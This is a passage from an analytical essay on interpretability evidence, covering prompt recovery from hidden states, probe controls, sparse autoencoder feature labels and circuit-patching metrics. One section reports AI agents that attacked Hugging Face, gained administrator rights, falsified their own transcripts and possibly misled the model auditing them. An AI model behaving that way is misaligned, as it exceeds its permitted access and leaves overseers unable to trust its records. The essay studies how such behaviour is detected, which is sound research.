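In a transformer, the saved copies are mostly at other positions. The residual streams at all positions of layer 10 determine everything at layer 20, so layer 20 as a whole can't hold more information about the prompt than layer 10 as a whole. The stream at a single position can gain information between those layers, because attention copies it from other positions. If researchers find a fact about the first word at the last position of layer 20 but not at the last position of layer 10, the result doesn't violate the theorem, and it doesn't show that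 the model worked the fact out between those layers.

Sober and Steel make the corresponding point about family trees. A hundred living species can hold more information about an ancient ancestor than about a more recent one if only two of them descend from the recent one. The theorem applies to each line of descent, but branching creates many lines, and each may preserve different information.

They also work out when the present state determines the past. The French mathematician Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire past from the exact state of the present. This is possible only if different pasts always lead to different presents. Even if each past state leads to exactly one present state, several pasts could lead to the same present, and perfect knowledge of that present wouldn't show which one occurred, as with the two coins.

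A present state can be evidence about a past one without such a strict relation. In an example from Sober and Steel, a past state of 0 leads to a present state of 0 with probability 0.96, and a past state of 1 leads to a present state of 1 with probability 0.98. Observing 0 now is 0.96/0.02 = 48 times as likely if the past state was 0 as if it was 1, far above the ratio of 8 that one convention requires for strong evidence. The past state may still be more likely to have been 1. If only one case in a hundred starts at 0, observing 0 now raises the probability that the past state was 0 to only about 33%.

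How quickly evidence about the past fades depends on the process. If a system keeps moving among its possible states with constant probabilities, then under some mild conditions information about its past shrinks exponentially towards zero. In a population without mutation, where a trait eventually spreads to everyone or dies out, some information is never lost. Suppose everyone in a population of 100 now has trait A. If the trait spread by chance, Sober and Steel's formulas imply that this outcome is 10 times as probable from a start of 50 individuals with the trait as from a start of 5. With selection for the trait, at a strength I chose for illustration, the ratio falls to about 2.4, because the trait would probably have taken over from either start. With comparable selection against it, the ratio rises to about 190.

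The same reasoning applies to a model's outputs. If a model answers that 17 × 24 is 408, the answer is hardly evidence about which method it used, because every sound method gives 408. An answer of 308 is more informative, because it is the result of adding 68 and 340 column by column and forgetting to carry the one. Training pushes models towards right answers by whatever method works, so the better the model, the less anyone can infer from its answers alone about how it got them.

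### Recovering the input

In 2025 a theorem appeared to put language models on the favourable side of Laplace's condition. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts lead to different internal states. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same result. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the final list of numbers at the last position when a model with weights $\theta$ reads prompt $s$, and $\theta_T$ for the weights after $T$ steps of training. Then, with probability one,

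$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. The theorem assumes that the model's components are smooth functions of a kind called real-analytic, that the starting weights come from an ordinary continuous random distribution, and that training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

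The proof starts with one pair of prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. The proof constructs one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states, which shows that the function isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have probability zero of landing in the set where the final states match. A training step can't squash a region that has volume into a set that has none, so this remains true after training. Because there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, the result extends from one pair to all of them.

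Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions, meaning different prompts with the same final state. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and public code, which gave about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 0.620 apart, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

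Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into a method for recovering prompts, called SIPIT. It needs the model's weights and the saved states at every position of one layer. It tries tokens for the first position, running the model on each, until the result matches the saved state. Then it keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The theorem implies that the state at the last position alone determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that, in general, there is a single correct answer and the difficulty is in computing it.

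*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) points out that any system that stores such hidden states is in effect storing the user's text. A developer that keeps activations to investigate incidents later is therefore also keeping its users' conversations, even if it doesn't save transcripts.

### Objections to the theorem

A blog post also called *Language models are injective and hence invertible* describes the immediate reaction to the paper's title as "this is nonsense", and calls the title misleading or deliberately provocative. Many parts of a transformer are not injective, and many different prompts that ask for "yes or no" get the same answer.

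Both facts are compatible with the theorem. A component may give the same result for two lists of numbers, but actual prompts may never produce both lists. And the theorem is about internal states, which contain far more than the answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the full set of next-token probabilities. Two prompts may both produce "yes", but the probabilities of the other tokens will differ at least slightly.

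The theorem's assumptions are a more serious problem. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) stresses that the theorem treats weights as real numbers with infinite precision. The guarantee that training preserves injectivity doesn't cover two common training practices, clipping (capping values that get too large) and low-precision updates. He tested Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. With activations rounded to 4 bits, he found a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none with 4-bit rounding, but they rounded the weights, whereas the activations are what matter for shrinking a log.

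On a real computer, the map from long texts to last-position states cannot be exactly injective, because there are more texts than possible states. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about $2^{78{,}000}$ texts of 5,000 tokens, so some of those texts must share a state. The colliding texts may all be gibberish, and the tests give no reason to expect collisions between ordinary prompts. This limit doesn't apply when the states at every position are saved, because the number of states grows with the length of the text.

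### Why the input is not the route

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that their result gives "a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses", and that when a probe fails, the information is not missing. If they are right, a probe's success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a state that identifies the whole prompt contains, in some form, every fact that anyone could work out from the prompt, including facts the model never used.

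Suppose a prompt contains a hard sum and, earlier in the text, its answer. The model answers correctly, and an investigator wants to know whether it calculated the answer or copied it. The investigator can recover the entire prompt from the saved states, but could do so equally well in either case, so the recovery is not evidence for one over the other.

The calculation can still be recovered. SIPIT runs the model on every candidate it tries, so once it has recovered the prompt, the investigator can also compute every activation of the run. Those activations come from re-running the model with its weights, so a transcript would have worked as well as the saved states. Even with every activation, the investigator still has to find out which part of the calculation produced the answer.

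Without the weights, we can learn much less about a run from its transcript. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, while the residual stream at a single layer and position can hold 65,536 bits. Neither the transcript nor the weights are enough alone, but together they determine every activation, apart from rounding.

### From finished weights back to training

People sometimes hope to infer a model's history from its weights, because training produced them. The data processing inequality also applies here, so no experiment on the finished model alone can yield more information about the training data than the weights contain.

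The injectivity proof shows that training steps don't collapse the volume of regions of possible weights, but this doesn't let an investigator work out a model's training history from its finished weights. Undoing a training step requires knowing the examples it used, which are exactly what the investigator is trying to find out. For example, if a single weight starts at 0 and ends at 0.4 after two updates, the updates may have been 0.1 and 0.3 in either order, 0.2 twice, or 0.9 followed by −0.5. A copy of the weight saved after the first update would distinguish these histories. Developers often save intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints. Together with the training data and records of the training runs, these are much better evidence about the model's history than the finished weights.

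Researchers can still infer some things about training from a model's finished weights. If a model recites a long and unusual passage word for word, the passage was very probably in its training data, because the model could hardly have produced it otherwise. A common skill such as adding numbers is not evidence of any particular source, because many different datasets could teach it. Researchers can check such inferences only when someone knows what the model was trained on, as with Gaperon's language-switching trigger.

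METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover what the agents' training had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

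### The records of the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigators had the agents' transcripts, which recorded both actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could not re-run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers.

The investigators checked the transcripts against the board by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they put the share of activity they held at a bit over 90%. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI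 had retrieved the exact time.

Some of the evidence came from agents that were trying to falsify it. The falsified parts of the transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR says that all the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. It says sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave no sign in a transcript, but it would then expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate severity. It also thinks it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board. But agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted the board by July 19, and OpenAI made the copy on July 20.

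The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, too long for people to read in full. The investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading and spot-checked what they could. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it. METR's account, that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, therefore depends on the attacking agents' written reasoning and partly on another model's summaries of it.

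OpenAI's description of the main model as encrypted suggests that its weights still exist. If so, someone with access could feed the transcripts back through it and recompute the activations. The gaps in the transcripts would limit how far the recomputed activations could be trusted, because every activation after a gap would come from an input the agent never had.

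## From a decodable state to a named content

Even when investigators have the activations, from a log or a good re-run, they still have to get from a list of 4,096 numbers to a word such as "rabbit" or "deception". Researchers usually first show that some property is decodable, often with a probe, and then name the state or feature they have found. Either step can fail even when the other succeeds.

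### Training and scoring a probe

Take the probe for lines that rhyme with "light". Researchers mark each line's activation $x$ with 1 if the line rhymes and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It gives each line a probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a single number. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the marks as well as they can, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then score the probe on new lines.

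An accuracy figure needs a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained probes on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Their probe for named entities (people, places and so on) was 93.5% accurate, and their probe for grammatical relations was 76.0% accurate. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1% on named entities and 11.4% on grammatical relations, so the second probe beat its baseline by far more. Many studies avoid this problem by reporting the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 no matter how common each label is.

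People conclude from a probe's good score that the activation contains the property and that the model uses it. The first conclusion is nearly trivial if, as Nikolaou and colleagues argue, internal states identify the whole prompt. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that when an encoding loses no information, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A probe's success is therefore informative only if the probe is too simple to do most of the computation itself.

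The second conclusion doesn't follow even from a linear probe's success, because the list $w$ belongs to the probe and the model may contain nothing like it. Suppose the next part of the model reads the activation through a matrix $M$ that sends the direction $w$ to zero. Then for any number $c$,

$$M(x + c\,w) = Mx$$

Adding $cw$ to the activation $x$ would change $w \cdot x$ by $c\lVert w\rVert^2$. This would be enough to change the readout from a confident "rhymes" to a confident "doesn't rhyme", but that part of the model would compute exactly what it computed before.

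### Controls for what the probe learned

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from ELMo, an early network that turns each word in a sentence into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. They also built a control task by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

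A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0. Because the bigger probe could learn even random tags this well, its extra 0.1 points on parts of speech are very weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

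*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike language, because "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, while a control task always gives it the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper traced the conflict to the assumption that activations can't help a probe predict random labels, which is wrong because activations identify the word. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but not whether it did so on the real task.

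Researchers still use this method, but now design the control to test for a specific error. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took hidden states from models' step-by-step reasoning and trained probes to predict whether patching a given state would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. The probes had therefore detected something besides position, but the control doesn't identify what it was.

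### Properties the task didn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) challenged the second conclusion in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it was useless for the task. They then probed the trained networks for tense, using other sentences, half of them in the present. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data.

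Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, and varying the tense in the training data again made almost no difference. In an artificial version, the networks had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b". The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance even though it was pure noise. Networks with smaller internal states retained less information about it.

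A negative result may be more informative than a positive one here, because the model can't be using tense at a point where no probe could decode it. But a failed test rules out only the kind of probe researchers tried. For example, if an activation stores two coin flips as two separate numbers, no linear probe can reliably detect whether the flips differ, although the next layer could easily compute it.

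Neuroscientists have also found that information decodable from the human brain is not always used. Hu and colleagues describe a study of human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

### Removing what the probe found

Elazar and colleagues tested use by deleting the property, which they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe and then removed the direction it relied on from every activation. For a single direction $w$, the altered activation is

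$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and $w \cdot x' = 0$, so the old probe can no longer tell one activation from another. A new probe may find a second direction that still works, so they repeated the procedure until new probes did hardly better than guessing the commonest label. Then they passed the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words. Since any damage to an activation might hurt, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

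| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without it | Word prediction without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing, yet deleting that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt. One possible explanation is that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them by this layer. These figures also come from runs in which the input included the word BERT was predicting. When that word was hidden, deleting the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with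 0.4 for random deletion, so BERT may use them a little in that setting.

The large effects in the table turned out to be less secure than the finding of no effect. Elazar and colleagues had removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to delete grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three properties. For two of them, including grammatical relations, removing random directions with the original method did more damage than removing the target, so the result gave no evidence that BERT used them.

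Mean projection, a newer method, finds the directions by comparing the average activation of each class with that of the rest, and it needed only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Removing them lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. This still supports the conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the effect shrank from 87 percentage points to 15. The removal method can also change which layer seems to show the largest effect. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced another newer method, found that the effect of removing part-of-speech information was concentrated in layer 11, whereas the original method had its largest effect at layer 6.

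### Readable thoughts

A recent study used both controls and removal to test a claim about reasoning. Most language models reason by writing out steps. A latent reasoning model instead feeds its internal state back in as the next input, several times, before it answers. Researchers have decoded these states, or "latent thoughts", and described the reasoning they appeared to show. When a model called Coconut solved puzzles about paths through a network of facts, its thoughts seemed to hold several candidate paths and then narrow them down. When another model, CODI, did arithmetic, its thoughts seemed to store intermediate results.

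Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, reproduced both patterns, then looked for them in a control. The control followed Coconut's training programme but used fixed, learned tokens in place of the fed-back states, so it lacked the supposed mechanism. It showed the same narrowing of paths as Coconut, and on arithmetic its states decoded into correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did.

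Aswal and colleagues also tested the models with the thoughts removed. Coconut's accuracy on the path puzzles went from 98.0% to 97.8%, so it hardly needed them. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's fell from 41.8% to 25.6%. A variant of Coconut with a scrambled training programme improved at arithmetic without its thoughts, from 30.8% to 39.1%. The thoughts plainly matter to some models on some tasks, but their readability was a poor guide to when they mattered. These are small models with six thoughts each, and Aswal and colleagues caution that a model may reach the answer another way when its thoughts are removed.

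### Putting a name on a feature

When researchers train a probe, they choose in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder gives them thousands of unnamed features, and a person or another language model has to name each one afterwards, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested features on 113 classification tasks and examined some of their labels closely. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all, so its label should have mentioned English. Another feature identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A third distinguished AI-written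 text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop.

The label "deception" on a feature could be wrong in several ways. If the passages that activate the feature most strongly show characters lying, it may be responding to the topic of lying, in which case it will also respond to an honest news report about a fraud trial. It may instead be responding to a style, such as pushy sales language, or to a word like "secretly". The passages can look the same in all three cases. Automatic scores for labels don't solve this, since they measure how well a description fits the activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores can't separate a trained network from a random one.

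A feature that seems to represent reasoning may only be responding to particular words, which is easy to test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) starts from features that are much stronger when a model reasons step by step. Such text is full of words like "Wait" and "But", so the researchers inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning and checked whether the feature responded. They conclude that sparse autoencoders can favour simple signals that accompany reasoning. Because these words and reasoning often occur together, the researchers don't treat them as competing explanations, but a feature that responds to "Wait" in a recipe is not reliable evidence that a model is reasoning.

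Evidence can also support a feature's label. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match a standard dataset's grammaticality labels. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them. On the sentences that the dataset had apparently mislabeled, the feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe. The feature's label, "ungrammatical", had predicted something that nobody used in writing it. But the researchers had also found the faulty dataset labels with the ordinary probe, so they didn't need the autoencoder to discover them.

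### Reverse inference

Brain researchers have argued about this kind of naming for twenty years. In 2006 the psychologist Russell Poldrack criticized what he called reverse inference, in which researchers see a brain region active during a task and conclude that people were using a particular mental process, because earlier studies showed that the process activates that region. The conclusion follows only if nothing else activates the region, and most regions respond to many things. Poldrack checked a textbook case, Broca's area and language, against a database of published studies. If the odds that a task involved language were even to begin with, activity in Broca's area raised the probability to only 69%.

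Bayes' theorem shows what such an inference needs. Write $D$ for "the passage is deceptive" and $F$ for "the feature fires":

$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F \mid D)\,P(D) + P(F \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}$$

A hypothetical feature fires on 90% of deceptive passages and 5% of others. If 100 of 10,000 passages are deceptive, it fires on 90 of those and 495 of the rest, so only 90 of its 585 firings, about 15%, are correct. If half the passages are deceptive, about 95% of the same feature's firings are correct. Researchers often test features on balanced sets, half deceptive and half honest. If only 1% of passages in ordinary use are deceptive, someone who relies on the 95% figure there will wrongly accuse the model most times the feature fires.

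Even a correct base rate doesn't show that the feature's name is right. Suppose the invented feature actually responds to pushy sales language, which appears in most of the deceptive passages and 500 of the honest ones. It fires on 450 of those 500 and on 45 of the remaining 9,400 honest passages. That adds up to the same 495, so the original figures still hold. But if an auditor uses the feature on a batch of sales letters, it fires on 90% of both the honest and the deceptive ones, so a firing doesn't help the auditor tell them apart.

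Poldrack's critics accepted the arithmetic but thought he had made reverse inference look worse than it is. The psychologist Florian Hutzler replied in 2014 that researchers know which task people were doing, and that only a few processes are plausible in a given task. He added that a region that is unselective across all experiments may be quite selective within one task. The philosopher Edouard Machery argued the same year that researchers mostly want to compare two hypotheses, and that activity can favour one over the other even when the base rates are unknown.

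Both replies also apply to features. In the first example, the feature is 18 times as likely to fire on a deceptive passage as on another, whatever the base rate, so its firing is evidence of deception. But Hutzler's point can also weaken the inference, because within the task of reading sales letters the ratio drops from 18 to 1. And an auditor who reports that a model was deceiving someone goes beyond comparing hypotheses and claims that deception was probable, which requires a base rate.

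### Features of the activations

A feature may have the wrong name, but a more radical worry is that it may not be a unit the model works with. The essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from Apollo Research, argues that methods which break up the activations of one layer at a time will tend to find "features of the activations", which are statistical patterns in the numbers. These can differ from "features of the model", the units that the model's own computations use.

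Activations inherit patterns from the data. If a model's two inputs always lie on some complicated curve, its activations will reflect the curve even if the model treats the inputs as unrelated. A researcher could find the curve, describe it correctly and still be wrong to think that the model uses it.

As a second example, suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use as few features at a time as possible. It can describe each object with one active feature ("red square") or with two ("red" and "square"), so it will learn the first description, although the model uses the second. The activations fit both descriptions, so determining which one the model uses requires examining the later layers.

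The essay also describes a layer that approximates $x^2$ by adding up the outputs of ten simple units. Later layers use only one combination of these outputs. The other nine dimensions are a by-product, but they also vary with $x$, so features found there could look meaningful.

Readers raised two good objections in the comments. The first was that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes, which should expose patterns that the model ignores. An Apollo researcher replied that anyone who has to consult the rest of the model to find the right features has conceded the essay's point. The second objection was that someone who wants to know what a model represents may not care how it divides things up, because "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red. The reply was that a layer's raw neurons also contain all the right information divided up wrongly,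 and nobody thinks that reading them is enough. The essay's defenders admit that its argument isn't conclusive.

The objection about translation seems right for some purposes. An auditor who only wants to detect deception can use any feature that reliably accompanies it, even if the model doesn't use that feature. But in that case, detection may fail in new situations, and a claim about how the model works still needs the distinction the essay draws.

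### When a state counts as a representation or a belief

Philosophers use the word "represent" more strictly than most interpretability papers do. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, describes the content of a representation as what an organism selectively tracks and uses to produce goal-directed behaviour. Past tense in the networks of Ravichander and colleagues would fail this test, because a probe could find it but the networks had no use for it in their task.

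In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a language model's internal state to represent a property of its input. The state must carry information about the property, and later parts of the model must use that information. The state must also be able to misrepresent, so that it could indicate a property the input lacks and the model would then behave as if the input had it. Philosophers have long insisted on the possibility of error, because without it a state would represent whatever activates it. The "living room" feature's failure to activate on the French phrase is a mistake if the feature represents living rooms, but not if it represents an English phrase. Researchers can't tell from the activations alone which description is correct, so they also have to look at what the model does with the feature.

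Belief asks for more. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein suggested in 2024 that an internal state should meet four conditions before anyone calls it a belief:

- it is mostly accurate on matters where the model ought to know the answer;
- it is coherent, so that a model which treats a sentence as true treats its negation as false;
- it works in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on geography also works on chemistry;
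- the model uses it in deciding what to output.

A probe that separates true sentences from false ones in one dataset meets at most the first.

One reply to these conditions is that a belief need not correspond to any single inner state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it reliably predicts what it will do. He described a designer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was accurate and useful to an opponent, but the tendency came from many rules working together, and nothing in the program explicitly represented it. On this view, a search for a feature that represents a belief could fail even when the model has the belief.

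Dennett's account makes belief easier to attribute, but a single activation still isn't enough evidence. Anthropic's auditors reported that Claude Opus 4.6 "believed, but did not say" that it was in a test. Both Dennett's account and Herrmann and Levinstein's would require evidence about behaviour to support that claim. For Herrmann and Levinstein, the state that the auditors decoded would have to affect what the model did. For Dennett, attributing the belief would have to help us predict the model's behaviour, for example that it would act differently once it had convincing signs that the situation was real.

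## What interventions show about causes

To find out whether a state affects what a model does, researchers have to change it and see what happens. Elazar and colleagues did this by deleting directions from BERT's activations. A more common method is activation patching. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on prompt A, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
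2. Run it on prompt B, "The Colosseum is in", and record its scores for "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run it on prompt B again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the new scores with those from step 2.

If "Paris" now outscores "Rome", inserting the activation was sufficient to change the answer. To test whether the component is also necessary, researchers run the model on prompt A and ablate the component, which means replacing its activation with one that lacks the information. If the answer is no longer "Paris", the component was necessary.

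A component can pass a test of sufficiency and fail a test of necessity, or the reverse. If two heads each carry the landmark's location, either may be sufficient and neither necessary. If the answer depends on both heads, each is necessary but not sufficient on its own. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that researchers often describe a successful patch as finding "the mechanism", when it shows only that the patched component can change the output.

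Neither test identifies the component's role, just as removing transistors told Jonas and Kording almost nothing about what each one computed.

### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) examines how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the repeated name's, averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences.

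"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output using path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's effect on chosen later components but not its other connections. It found 26 heads that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Name Mover Heads copy a name to the output. S-Inhibition Heads reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to the repeated name, and earlier heads detect the repetition.

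Wang and colleagues did not rely only on removals to support these roles. To check that the Name Mover Heads copy names, they fed the model's internal states for various names through the heads' weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also patched activations from different kinds of sentences into the heads that detect repetition. Activations from sentences with altered position information lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore pass on where the repeated name first appeared, and very little about which name it is.

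They then tested the circuit as a whole. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when they ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ the same average for the full model. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is which but keeps, for example, the fact that the next word should be a name.

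A circuit $C$ is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model $M$, meaning $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. This gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

Faithfulness isn't enough, however. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful but only half the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore defined completeness by removing the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model and comparing the results:

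$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

For a complete circuit, this difference is small for every choice of $K$ within the circuit. In the example, if $K$ is the whole first circuit, the model still works through the second, but the proposed explanation has nothing left. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try them all. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences, but a search that picked heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit isn't complete.

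Minimality means that the circuit contains no idle parts. For each head $v$, they looked for a set $K$ whose removal would make $v$ matter, so that

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

Faithfulness can be misleading on its own. A simpler circuit that left out two groups of heads had a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit. But the simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads.

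Some later papers use "completeness" for an easier test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ablate the circuit itself and check that the behaviour disappears, which tests only one of the possible sets, $K = C$. This would expose the missing second circuit in the example, but it could miss the mixed sets that the search found in GPT-2 small.

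Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, it should make more errors when both names occur twice, for instance when a sentence about Mary having a good day is added before the one in which John gives away the milk. On such sentences, it ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

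### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% also depends on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit in other reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections between heads but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the specified token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. They consider this method closest to the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they ablated at every token position, and when they took replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average.

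The score even depended on whether researchers averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both pairs average 2.25, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues tried both methods and got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages.

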